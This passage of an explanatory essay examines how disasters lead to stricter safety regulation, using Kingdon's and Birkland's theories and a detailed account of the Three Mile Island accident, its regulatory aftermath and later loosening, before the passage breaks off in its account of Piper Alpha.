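# Disasters as triggers for stricter safety regulation

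## How a disaster can change safety rules

Governments often make safety rules much stricter after a visible disaster. Political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, and the death toll alone is a poor predictor of how the rules will change. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody directly, yet it changed the rules for the whole American nuclear industry. COVID-19 had killed more than two million people by early 2021. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) examines the eleven laws that the United States Congress passed in response between March and August 2020. It found that they funded tests, medical care and economic relief but did not try to change institutions to prevent another pandemic. It adds that school shootings regularly get politicians' attention but seldom lead to new policy.

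Besides Three Mile Island, the usual examples of disasters that changed the rules are the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The early weeks after such events are similar. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in their *Introduction* to a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describe heavy press coverage, criticism of the regulators and demands for action. Agencies, legislative committees, think tanks and official commissions then investigate the causes and debate which changes to adopt, "if any".

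Tightening is a change in law, regulation or enforcement that imposes stricter safety requirements on operators or developers. Much of what governments do after a disaster, such as making relief payments, funding research and setting up commissions of inquiry, does not count as tightening.

### Kingdon's three streams and the policy window

The most widely used account of how disasters lead to new policy comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which is about the US federal government. Kingdon argued that three kinds of activity, which he called streams, go on all the time, more or less independently of one another. He was arguing against the idea that policymakers notice a problem, neutral officials draw up possible solutions, and the policymakers pick the best one. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*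 (Cairney, 2018) calls that idea "the biggest work of fiction in policy studies".

The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. Officials learn of them through indicators such as accident rates, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events such as disasters. Kingdon wrote that problems "need a little push", since indicators and feedback alone are often too weak to prompt a response.

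The policy stream consists of proposed remedies. Specialists in agencies, universities, companies and campaign groups draft, criticise, merge, revise and reintroduce these proposals over years and sometimes decades, usually when there is no crisis. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the most successful proposals are thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement.

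The politics stream includes the party balance in government, pressure from interest groups, and the national mood, by which Kingdon meant what elected officials believe the public wants. An election can shift this stream, as can a much smaller event, such as the appointment of a new judge.

Suppose a refinery explodes. For years, inspectors have reported corroded valves and an engineering society has circulated a draft rule on automatic shut-off, but ministers have not wanted to quarrel with the oil companies over it. The explosion makes valves a leading news story and the ministers' reluctance politically damaging. For a few weeks or months, a recognised problem, an available remedy and favourable politics coincide, so policy can change. Kingdon called such a period a policy window. Someone still has to connect the three by persuading the minister that the draft rule is the right response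 to the explosion, a step Kingdon called coupling.

An explosion changes much less if no rule has already been drafted. Attention shifts within weeks, but a workable remedy takes years to develop, so policymakers who start looking for one on the day of the disaster are too late. Cairney thinks newcomers to politics find this the hardest part of the theory to believe, since most people assume that solutions come after problems. He compares the policy window to a space launch, which controllers will abort unless every condition is right at the same time. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a summary of Kingdon's argument, lists the ways windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or the advocates never settle on a single alternative.

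A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that prepares a remedy and pushes for it when a policy window opens. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, includes officials, politicians, interest groups and ordinary citizens among them. According to Cairney's reading of the research, successful policy entrepreneurs tell a persuasive story about the problem, prepare a feasible remedy before the problem gets attention, and adapt their tactics to the window. Kingdon compared those in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, but Cairney thinks those in smaller systems can help create the wave.

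When a disaster opens a window for policy change, the policy adopted may not address that disaster. Petridou and colleagues retell an earlier scholar's account of how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to make the case for invading Iraq. People who already have a proposal ready are better placed to use such a window, even if their proposal is poor or irrelevant.

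Many analysts use Kingdon's terms less carefully than he did. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count over 30,000 citations of his book and repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same words without sharing definitions. The danger is circular reasoning, because an analyst can claim after any policy change that a window opened, and after any failure to change that the streams did not meet. The theory helps explain a policy change only if analysts can show separately, from dated documents, that the problem was visible, the remedy existed and the politics had shifted.

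### From the event to the new rule

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, narrowed it in 1997, and DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, give his full definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and that harm affects, or could affect, a particular place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

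Birkland used the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. An event becomes a focusing event when it draws attention to a problem.

An event can count as a focusing event in Birkland's sense without killing anyone, as Three Mile Island does, because possible future harm is enough. A "warning shot" would also count. People in the debate over artificial intelligence use that term for a survivable event that reveals a much larger danger and might prompt action. The condition that policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time is probably important. A company or agency that learns of a problem well in advance can settle on an explanation before the public hears of it, which it cannot do when an explosion happens on live television. Officials knew of the new coronavirus at least a week before most of the public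 did, which is one reason DeLeo and colleagues deny that COVID-19 was a focusing event.

Birkland places three steps between a disaster and a change in policy: attention rises, groups mobilise, and the government's agenda changes. The process can stop at any of these steps.

Attention is the easiest response for a disaster to produce. Most disasters bring at least a brief rise in critical coverage and in interest from policymakers. According to Birkland's (2005) lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, the size of the rise depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, the number of participants in the discussion, and their tone towards existing policy. Familiarity reduces this attention. People on a hurricane coast get warnings, evacuate, come back, and grow used to living with storms.

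For the rules to change, attention then has to draw organised groups into the debate. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that some groups try to expand the issue after an event while others try to contain it. Much of their disagreement is about the cause. Advocates of stricter rules argue that the disaster would not have happened "if only" someone had acted, while the people responsible have good reason to blame bad luck. Birkland's slides list an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference as explanations offered for the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska. Blaming the captain suggests a different remedy from blaming the government, and an act of God suggests none.

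After a disaster, an issue can reach the government's agenda without leading to new rules. DeLeo and colleagues say it reaches the agenda when a government begins to explore what it might do about the failure that the event exposed. School shootings get that far in the United States, but the subject divides people so sharply that each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the other. The extra attention leads to more argument but few new laws.

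Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) credits public anger over the Exxon Valdez spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed. Congress had therefore been arguing over remedies long before the tanker struck the reef. Birkland judged that Three Mile Island had less concrete results, in a political arena that was already polarised. Yet nuclear rules changed a great deal. He probably reached that judgement because he was studying how issues get onto the political agenda, while the nuclear regulator and the industry itself made most of the changes. Looking only for new statutes therefore misses a good part of the effect of disasters.

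DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters simply give existing institutions more money, without lawmakers asking whether the old policy had worked. Following the political scientist Peter May, they distinguish two kinds of learning that might lie behind a law, though the passage of a law is not evidence of either. Instrumental learning is about which policy tools work, such as whether airport screening is better done by federal employees or private contractors. Social learning is a deeper change in how policymakers understand the causes of the problem.

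In the United States, earthquakes seem to have influenced safety policy more than hurricanes have, though both kill people and wreck cities. Birkland's slides match California laws to the earthquakes that prompted them. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 led to the Field Act on school construction. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to laws on hospitals, building near faults and instruments to record strong shaking. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, but a comparable programme for wind hazards followed only in 2004. Birkland could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the earthquakes had.

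He offers several reasons. Earthquakes had a large professional community of scientists and engineers who pressed for a national programme. They come without warning, which makes people dread them more. The big ones repeatedly struck the same state. The remedies were engineering measures, while protection against hurricanes calls for limits on where people may build, which voters dislike. Because the two hazards differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Still, Kingdon's theory would lead one to look for such a professional community, and in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) Birkland lists advocacy groups and ready-made policy ideas among the conditions for turning awareness into policy, along with media attention and an issue that matters to much of the public.

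California's list of laws also casts doubt on how much any single disaster can change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience with the same problem accumulates, rather than after one-off events. If so, the disaster credited with a new rule is often only the latest in a series.

### Whether the stricter rules last

A ratchet is a tightening of safety rules that lasts after public attention fades. Two older theories differ on whether to expect one.

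Downs (1972), an economist writing about the environment, described an "issue-attention cycle". A bad condition first worries a few experts, and it is usually worse then than when the public takes an interest. A dramatic series of events then alarms the public and makes people eager to solve the problem. Interest declines as people see what a solution would cost, and the issue then gets only occasional bursts of attention. In this cycle, a regulator who needs three years to write a safety rule will publish it after the public has stopped caring, while the companies that must pay for it still care.

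Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, the political scientists behind the theory of punctuated equilibrium, expect more lasting change. They argue that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at a time, and so leave most subjects to small communities of specialists. They call it a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates such a community. The monopoly rests on a favourable public image of the activity and dampens pressure for change, so policy moves slowly for years. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, take civilian nuclear power as an example. Specialists ran it undisturbed while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents had led people to associate nuclear power with danger.

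When an issue moves from specialists to Congress and the president, feedback starts to reinforce change instead of resisting it, and each step makes the next one easier. Newcomers who want to rewrite the rules get involved, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. The trigger may be one "mighty blow" or many small events that add up. Reform can still fail at this stage. If it succeeds, the newcomers create institutions to lock it in, and these remain after the public loses interest and the issue returns to the specialists.

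Downs wrote mainly about attention and Baumgartner and Jones about institutions, so both accounts can be true of the same disaster. People may forget it while the agency remains. Downs accepted that problems that have been through the cycle receive more attention and effort on average than those still undiscovered. Peters and Hogwood tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), using 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity in a policy area fell after its peak, but not to its original level. In the areas where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

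Peters and Hogwood's findings only partly support the idea of a ratchet, because they counted changes to organisations, including abolitions, and an agency can survive for decades while it loses inspectors and grants more generous exemptions. Birkland's slides contain a small example. In April 2005 he noted that Hurricane Andrew had led to a more professional Federal Emergency Management Agency, and added in brackets, "but is this a long-run change?" Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August. The last part of his 2006 book is titled "Hurricane Katrina and the Unlearning of Lessons".

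### Five questions to ask of a disaster

It is easy to say of any strict rule that a disaster produced it. Testing the claim takes answers to five questions.

1. What warnings came before? They include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm and did not. If regulators had known of the same fault for years and left it alone, the harm itself probably made the difference. If they were already at work on it, the disaster may only have hurried them.
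2. What remedy was ready, and who had prepared it? Kingdon's theory implies that a strict new rule will usually turn out to be an old proposal. A remedy that someone invented from nothing after the event would count against him.
3. Who acted: the legislature, the regulator or the industry? Standards that companies adopt for themselves fall outside the definition of tightening unless a law or a regulator stands behind them, but they can change practice faster than either.
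4. How long did it take? The response lag is the time from a disaster to the date on which the new rules bind. The date of a minister's promise, or even of a law's passage, can precede that date by years, and operators may go on working under the old rules in the meantime.
5. What survives in 2026? The text of a rule is the easy part to check. Budgets, inspections, waivers and later amendments show whether anyone still has to obey it.

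## Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the plant's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept giving off heat. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed that it had closed. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the high level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. Fearing that the system was overfilling, they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water fell below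 the top of the core, which overheated and partly melted.

Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, the roughly two million people living around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of extra radiation. A chest X-ray gives about 6. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which investigated for President Jimmy Carter, concluded that the accident might cause no extra cancer deaths and that its worst health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

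Residents' stress was understandable. On the third day, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel was about to explode, and they discussed evacuating everyone. A later survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people had left. The agency took about two days to realize that the core was badly damaged, so neither it nor the company could explain the accident when the public heard about it.

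### The warning from Davis-Besse

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open in their reactor, which was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes, so nothing serious followed.

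Several people recognised the danger. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that if the same event had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the core would have been uncovered. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the likely error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, also analysed the problem, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest his superiors, then bypassed them and met two of the agency's five commissioners one week before the accident.

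None of this reached the people running the reactors. The NRC did publish an account of the Davis-Besse event, but it listed the event as a "valve malfunction" and left out the fact that the operators had interrupted the cooling. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the manufacturer had not told its customers. A government study of 1974 had also shown that small leaks were much likelier than the huge pipe breaks that regulators spent their time on. On that study's figures, the Kemeny Commission noted, the country should have expected an accident like this one by 1979. (The President's Commission took its usual name from its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.)

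Davis-Besse was a near miss, and technically almost the same accident as Three Mile Island. Engineers and officials knew of the problem in 1977 and 1978, but none could get the attention of anyone with the power to act. The commission called this a lack of "closure," meaning that staff raised safety questions and studied them to some depth but never settled them.

### From emergency orders to binding rules

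The first changes came within days, and some of them were wrong. On 5 April the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two of their main coolant pumps running if the emergency cooling came on. On 26 July it told them to switch the pumps off instead. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences to new plants. Most of the country's 72 operating reactors kept running, but another 92 had construction permits, and the pause mattered a great deal to companies with nearly finished plants that were earning nothing. The NRC began to license low-power testing again in February 1980, and in August 1980 it issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to the North Anna plant in Virginia.

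The twelve-member Kemeny Commission reported on 30 October 1979. It judged the equipment good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. It did not mainly blame the operators, because their training had left them unprepared and the written procedures were confusing. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, with nothing to distinguish the important ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind and at one point jammed.

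Several of the investigators' findings explain why more rules of the old kind would not have helped. The training programme at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. However, a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average mark. The NRC closely reviewed only the equipment that the utility had classed as "safety-related". The relief valve was not in that class because a block valve behind it could shut off a leak, and the block valve was left out because the relief valve was in front of it.

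The commission thought that the rules had become so long and complex that utilities confused obeying them with being safe. It also found that the NRC kept some attitudes of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress had split the two jobs in 1974 to prevent this. One serving NRC commissioner testified that the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, and reviewing each new plant's safety, management and emergency plans before the NRC licensed it.

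The Kemeny Commission did not propose to stop building reactors and took no position on whether the country should have nuclear power. Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, complained that its members had worded the report carefully to avoid clear answers, and pointed to the bipartisan praise in Congress and the relief in the industry. Carter kept the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave its chairman more authority.

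The NRC then had to turn many recommendations from the Kemeny Commission and its own inquiries into requirements. In May 1980 it published an action plan, NUREG-0660, which listed the tasks with priorities and schedules. In November 1980 it published NUREG-0737, a shorter list of the items that the NRC's commissioners had approved for plants to carry out, with technical details and deadlines. NUREG documents are staff publications and are not legally binding, so the NRC made the items binding by issuing orders and writing them into the plants' licences.

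Many of the items address a particular failure at Three Mile Island. Plants had to install an indicator showing whether a relief valve was actually open, and instruments to warn operators that the core was losing its cooling. Each shift had to include an adviser with engineering training. Utilities had to rewrite their emergency procedures, review the design of their control rooms, and put the most important readings on one display. Most of these rules are prescriptive, meaning they specify which equipment or procedure a plant must use.

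The NRC had considered at least one of these remedies, requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents, as early as 1975. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, objected that such instruments would deal with accidents more severe than any that plants had to be designed for, and the requirement stalled. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal existed in the policy stream, but opposition in the politics stream blocked it until the accident.

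The response lag varied widely by item. Plants could add an adviser to each shift within months, but reviewing and rebuilding control rooms continued through the 1980s. About a decade after the accident, the NRC was still publishing reports on which plants had finished which items.

Training changed more slowly than the equipment. In 1979 the Babcock & Wilcox simulator used to train Three Mile Island's operators could not reproduce what they faced on 28 March, when the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. By the late 1980s the NRC was requiring simulators that behaved like the operators' own plant. It also required programmes to guard against alcohol and drug use among plant workers, and stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. It had first received authority for resident inspectors in 1977, so here too the accident expanded an existing programme.

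### The emergency-planning rule

Before the accident, the NRC required utilities to plan for radiation only inside a "low population zone", which at Three Mile Island had a radius of two miles. States could choose whether to submit emergency plans for the NRC's approval, and Pennsylvania had no approved plan. None of the local communities within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan. During the accident, officials discussed evacuating people up to twenty miles away, and county staff drew up the plans in a hurry while the reactor was still in danger. The Kemeny Commission found evidence that the NRC had neglected emergency planning partly because it trusted the reactors' safeguards and partly to avoid alarming the public.

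In August 1980 the NRC adopted a rule that made adequate state and local emergency plans a condition for an operating licence. Utilities and local governments had to plan for sheltering or moving people within about ten miles, and for keeping contaminated food and water from people within about fifty. The rule took effect in November 1980, a little over nineteen months after the accident. That was fast for a federal regulation, because the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had already proposed the ten-mile and fifty-mile zones in a joint report in December 1978, three months before the accident created the political opportunity to adopt them.

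The rule also gave states and counties a new power. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not safely evacuate people in an accident at the nearly finished Shoreham plant, and New York State refused to help plan for one. Shoreham never went into commercial operation.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities moved faster than the government. They had already set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when the Kemeny Commission reported, and the commissioners suggested that INPO could set the industry's own safety standards. The commission wanted standards of excellence above the NRC's minimum, backed by independent evaluations. INPO opened in Atlanta in December 1979, and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

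About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. They watch operators, maintenance crews and managers at work and compare their work with the best practice in the industry. They then report privately to the company's chief executive and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also accredits training programmes. It circulates accounts of faults and mistakes among plants, which nobody did after Davis-Besse.

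INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down, but at an annual meeting chief executives learn, in front of their peers, how their plants compare with the others. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The companies have a strong common interest in safety at every plant, because a serious accident at the worst one could lead to new rules, or closure, for all of them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

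INPO's peer pressure works best when a regulator can close the plant. In 1987 the NRC found operators asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and ordered it to shut down. INPO then told the company bluntly that its management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left within months. INPO's criticism might have had the same result if the plant had still been running, but the shutdown added pressure because an idle reactor costs its owner a great deal every day.

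INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which probably makes companies more candid with it, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether the ratings are fair. In the mid-1980s the NRC chose to rely on INPO's accreditation of training instead of issuing binding rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that a 1982 law required more, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993. Until then, much of the change in training was real but was not tightening in the sense used here. Some writers on AI have since proposed a similar body for AI developers.

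### What the accident changed and what it did not

Orders for new reactors in the United States collapsed before the accident, so the common claim that it ended reactor building there is mostly wrong. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Growth in demand for electricity had slowed after the oil shock of 1973, and interest rates had risen. The energy economist Charles Komanoff estimated in 1981 that the cost of building a unit of nuclear capacity rose by more than 140 percent, after inflation, between plants finished in 1971 and those finished in 1978. The accident may have made it harder for orders to recover. People also often credit it with the strictness of American nuclear rules.

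Safety requirements were already growing fast in the 1970s, before the accident, and part of the rise in costs came from them. The complaint that the rules had become too voluminous dates from the Kemeny report, before any of the post-accident rules existed. In 1975 the NRC had issued a Standard Review Plan, a detailed account of what its staff would look for in an application. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that year had led to new work on fire protection. Anyone projecting the trend of the 1970s forward would have predicted stricter regulation in the 1980s even without the accident.

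The accident did change which plants had to comply. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had been reluctant to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed. The NRC had not applied the 1975 plan to reactors with earlier construction permits, including Three Mile Island's second reactor. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, had told a congressional committee that the agency had not imposed stricter emergency plans on operating plants because it had to balance cost against safety. The committee could find no significant cost. After the accident, the NRC imposed its new list on both old and new plants. The rules also shifted from pipes and pumps towards operators, procedures and evacuation. Neither change looks like a continuation of the earlier trend, and I would credit the accident with both.

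Congress did much less, as Birkland found. In November 1979 the House voted down a proposed six-month halt to new construction permits. A 1980 law backed the new approach to emergency planning and raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000, but Congress did not restructure the NRC as the Kemeny Commission had asked. Each side of the nuclear debate could interpret the accident in its own way because it had badly damaged a reactor but hurt almost nobody. The NRC already had the legal power to impose most of the changes without Congress.

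The timing also gives reason to doubt that the size of the harm determined the size of the response. In 1979 nobody knew how badly the core had melted. The Kemeny Commission cited an NRC estimate that between zero and a few tons of fuel might have liquefied in one particular way, and other experts doubted even that. Crews removed the top of the reactor vessel in 1984, began taking out the fuel in 1985, and found that roughly half the core had melted. By then the NRC had written most of the new requirements.

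### Did the plants become safer?

The usual measures of reactor performance improved a great deal. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. Workers received lower doses of radiation. Reactors produced a little under 60 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, about two-thirds in 1990 and nearly 90 percent in 2000. The NRC says that the changes after the accident "significantly enhanced" safety, though it is not the most neutral judge of its own rules.

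It is difficult to say how much of this the new rules caused, because they applied to every plant at about the same time, leaving no unaffected American plants for comparison. INPO also began work in the same months as the NRC's programme. Operators were gaining experience, and by the 1990s few new reactors were opening, so fewer plants were in the early period when faults are most common. Output also depends on commercial incentives. Much of its later rise followed the opening of electricity markets to competition, when companies that specialised in running reactors bought them from local utilities and had good reason to keep them running. The fall in unplanned shutdowns is better evidence for the post-accident changes, because much of it came in the 1980s and INPO directly targeted shutdowns. But shutdowns are only an indirect measure of the risk of another core melting, and there have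 been too few such accidents to measure that risk directly.

What happened later at Davis-Besse is a reason not to be too confident in these reforms. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity through the steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. By then the plant had resident inspectors, INPO evaluations, and a list of lessons from Three Mile Island to which it had inadvertently contributed.

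### What survives in late 2026

The main requirements adopted after the accident stayed in place, with few exceptions, for more than forty years, long after the public had stopped thinking about it. By that test they are a ratchet, meaning that rules tightened after a disaster stay tight. But since 2024, Congress and the president have pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission toward looser regulation.

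The ADVANCE Act of 2024 left the post-1979 rules in place but required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went much further. It called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations within eighteen months, by 23 November 2026. By March 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the agency planned to publish 21 proposed rules by the end of July and was also working on six final rules.

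The proposal most relevant to the 1979 accident came out on 1 July 2026. The NRC (2026) called the 553-page document the most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades, and Chairman Ho Nieh said that it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that any reactor could use performance-based emergency planning, which until now has been open mainly to small and novel designs. The size of the planning zone would depend on the particular plant's risk. The NRC would loosen some requirements for exercises, public alert systems and changes to emergency plans, but it would keep the central test of reasonable assurance that people can and will be protected in an emergency.

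Some of this is closer to the views of Kemeny's commissioners than it looks. They disliked rigid rules, wanted equipment graded by its importance to safety, and wanted planners to calculate likely radiation at different distances for a range of accidents. They also saw officials nearly order an evacuation because of a mistake. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* reports that the NRC is also considering a rule to ensure that protective actions do more good than harm, since long displacement can kill vulnerable people.

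The main question is whether to trust the risk calculation. The two-mile zone at Three Mile Island also came from a calculation, and it was useless when the accident took a form the engineers had not studied. Supporters of the change can answer that risk analysis is far better than it was, and that a very small reactor holds too little radioactive material to threaten people ten miles away. That is a good argument for small reactors but a weaker one for large reactors of the kind that melted in 1979, which the proposal would now also cover.

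As of November 2026 this was still a proposal, and the ten-mile zone still applied to the large plants. Nieh said in July that he hoped to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027. In June the NRC also proposed replacing its "decades-old prescriptive requirements" on security and fitness for duty. It counts the fitness-for-duty requirements among the changes that followed the accident. The NRC's overhaul of its programme for inspecting and rating operating reactors could matter as much as any of these changes. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) mentions the overhaul among the year's reforms.

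The Kemeny Commission wanted to strengthen the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, and let it start the process of making a new safety rule. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that narrows the committee's role instead. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days, and it will no longer review emergency preparedness outside the plant. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The House has passed a bill to write the narrower role into law.

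A second final rule, on contested licensing hearings, applies to cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the rule sets strict deadlines for hearings and decisions. The agency dropped some of its harsher proposals, including limits on people who appear without a lawyer. Kemeny's commissioners had also wanted less repetition in licensing, but they wanted the hearing boards to pursue any safety issue, even one that nobody had raised. By contrast, a bill that the House passed in November would let the NRC skip some hearings when nobody asks for one.

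Nuclear power divided Congress in 1979, but the politics have changed since then. Keith (2026) reports in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that a bill on recycling nuclear fuel passed that same week by 397 votes to 2. Majorities like that give supporters of looser rules a policy window of their own, and they had spent years preparing proposals.

The NRC's staff and purpose may matter more than any single rule. The agency has been losing people faster than usual, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The executive order directs the agency to refocus on "encouraging new nuclear power development",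 in the words of Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission treated the same attitude toward promoting nuclear power as one of the reasons for the accident.

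## Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by a subsidiary of the American company Occidental Petroleum. At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, gas condensate, a light liquid that easily forms flammable vapour, leaked from a pump's pipework and exploded. The blast cut the main power supply, disabled the control room and started a large oil fire. Pipelines carrying high-pressure gas from other fields ran through the platform, and the heat burst several of them over the next hour and a half. Most of the platform collapsed into the sea that night.

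The fire killed 167 men, including two rescuers. Many of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land because of the smoke and flames. No one in charge made a systematic attempt to lead them out. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped. Crews on two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline system while Piper Alpha burned.

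The harm was much harder to dispute than at Three Mile Island. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told the House of Commons in November 1990 that Piper Alpha was Britain's worst industrial accident in more than fifty years (Hansard, 1990). Politicians argued instead about who should regulate offshore platforms, and how.

### The pump, the permit and the handover

Maintenance and production crews on a platform work on the same equipment, often on different shifts. A permit-to-work system is meant to stop them from endangering each other. Each maintenance job needs a written permit from a central point, so that anyone about to start a machine can find out whether someone has taken it apart.

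On 6 July, a day-shift crew removed a safety valve from one of two condensate pumps and took it away for testing. They did not refit it that day, and the metal plate covering the open pipe was not leak-tight. The valve work had one permit, and a general overhaul of the same pump, which had not begun, had another. When the second pump failed that evening, the night shift tried to start the first. Nobody had told them at the shift handover that the valve was missing.

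Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had to reconstruct much of what happened because key witnesses had died and most of the equipment stayed on the seabed. He had no doubt about the failings of the permit system, though, and in a 2018 speech he recalled his finding that the permits were "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

Occidental had already had a warning in September 1987, when a rigger died on Piper Alpha after the night shift improvised a lifting job without a further permit or enough information from the day shift. The company's own board of inquiry did not examine how well the shifts briefed each other. The Department of Energy investigated and prosecuted the company, and a court fined it, but handovers did not improve.

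The company also had warnings about the gas pipelines. Consultants advised in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. Early in 1988 an Occidental engineering manager reported that such a fire could destroy the structure's strength within 10 to 15 minutes. Managers rejected seabed valves and fireproofing for the steelwork as impractical. They relied on emergency valves and a water system that the first explosion disabled. Even with the pumps running, scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads, a long-standing fault.

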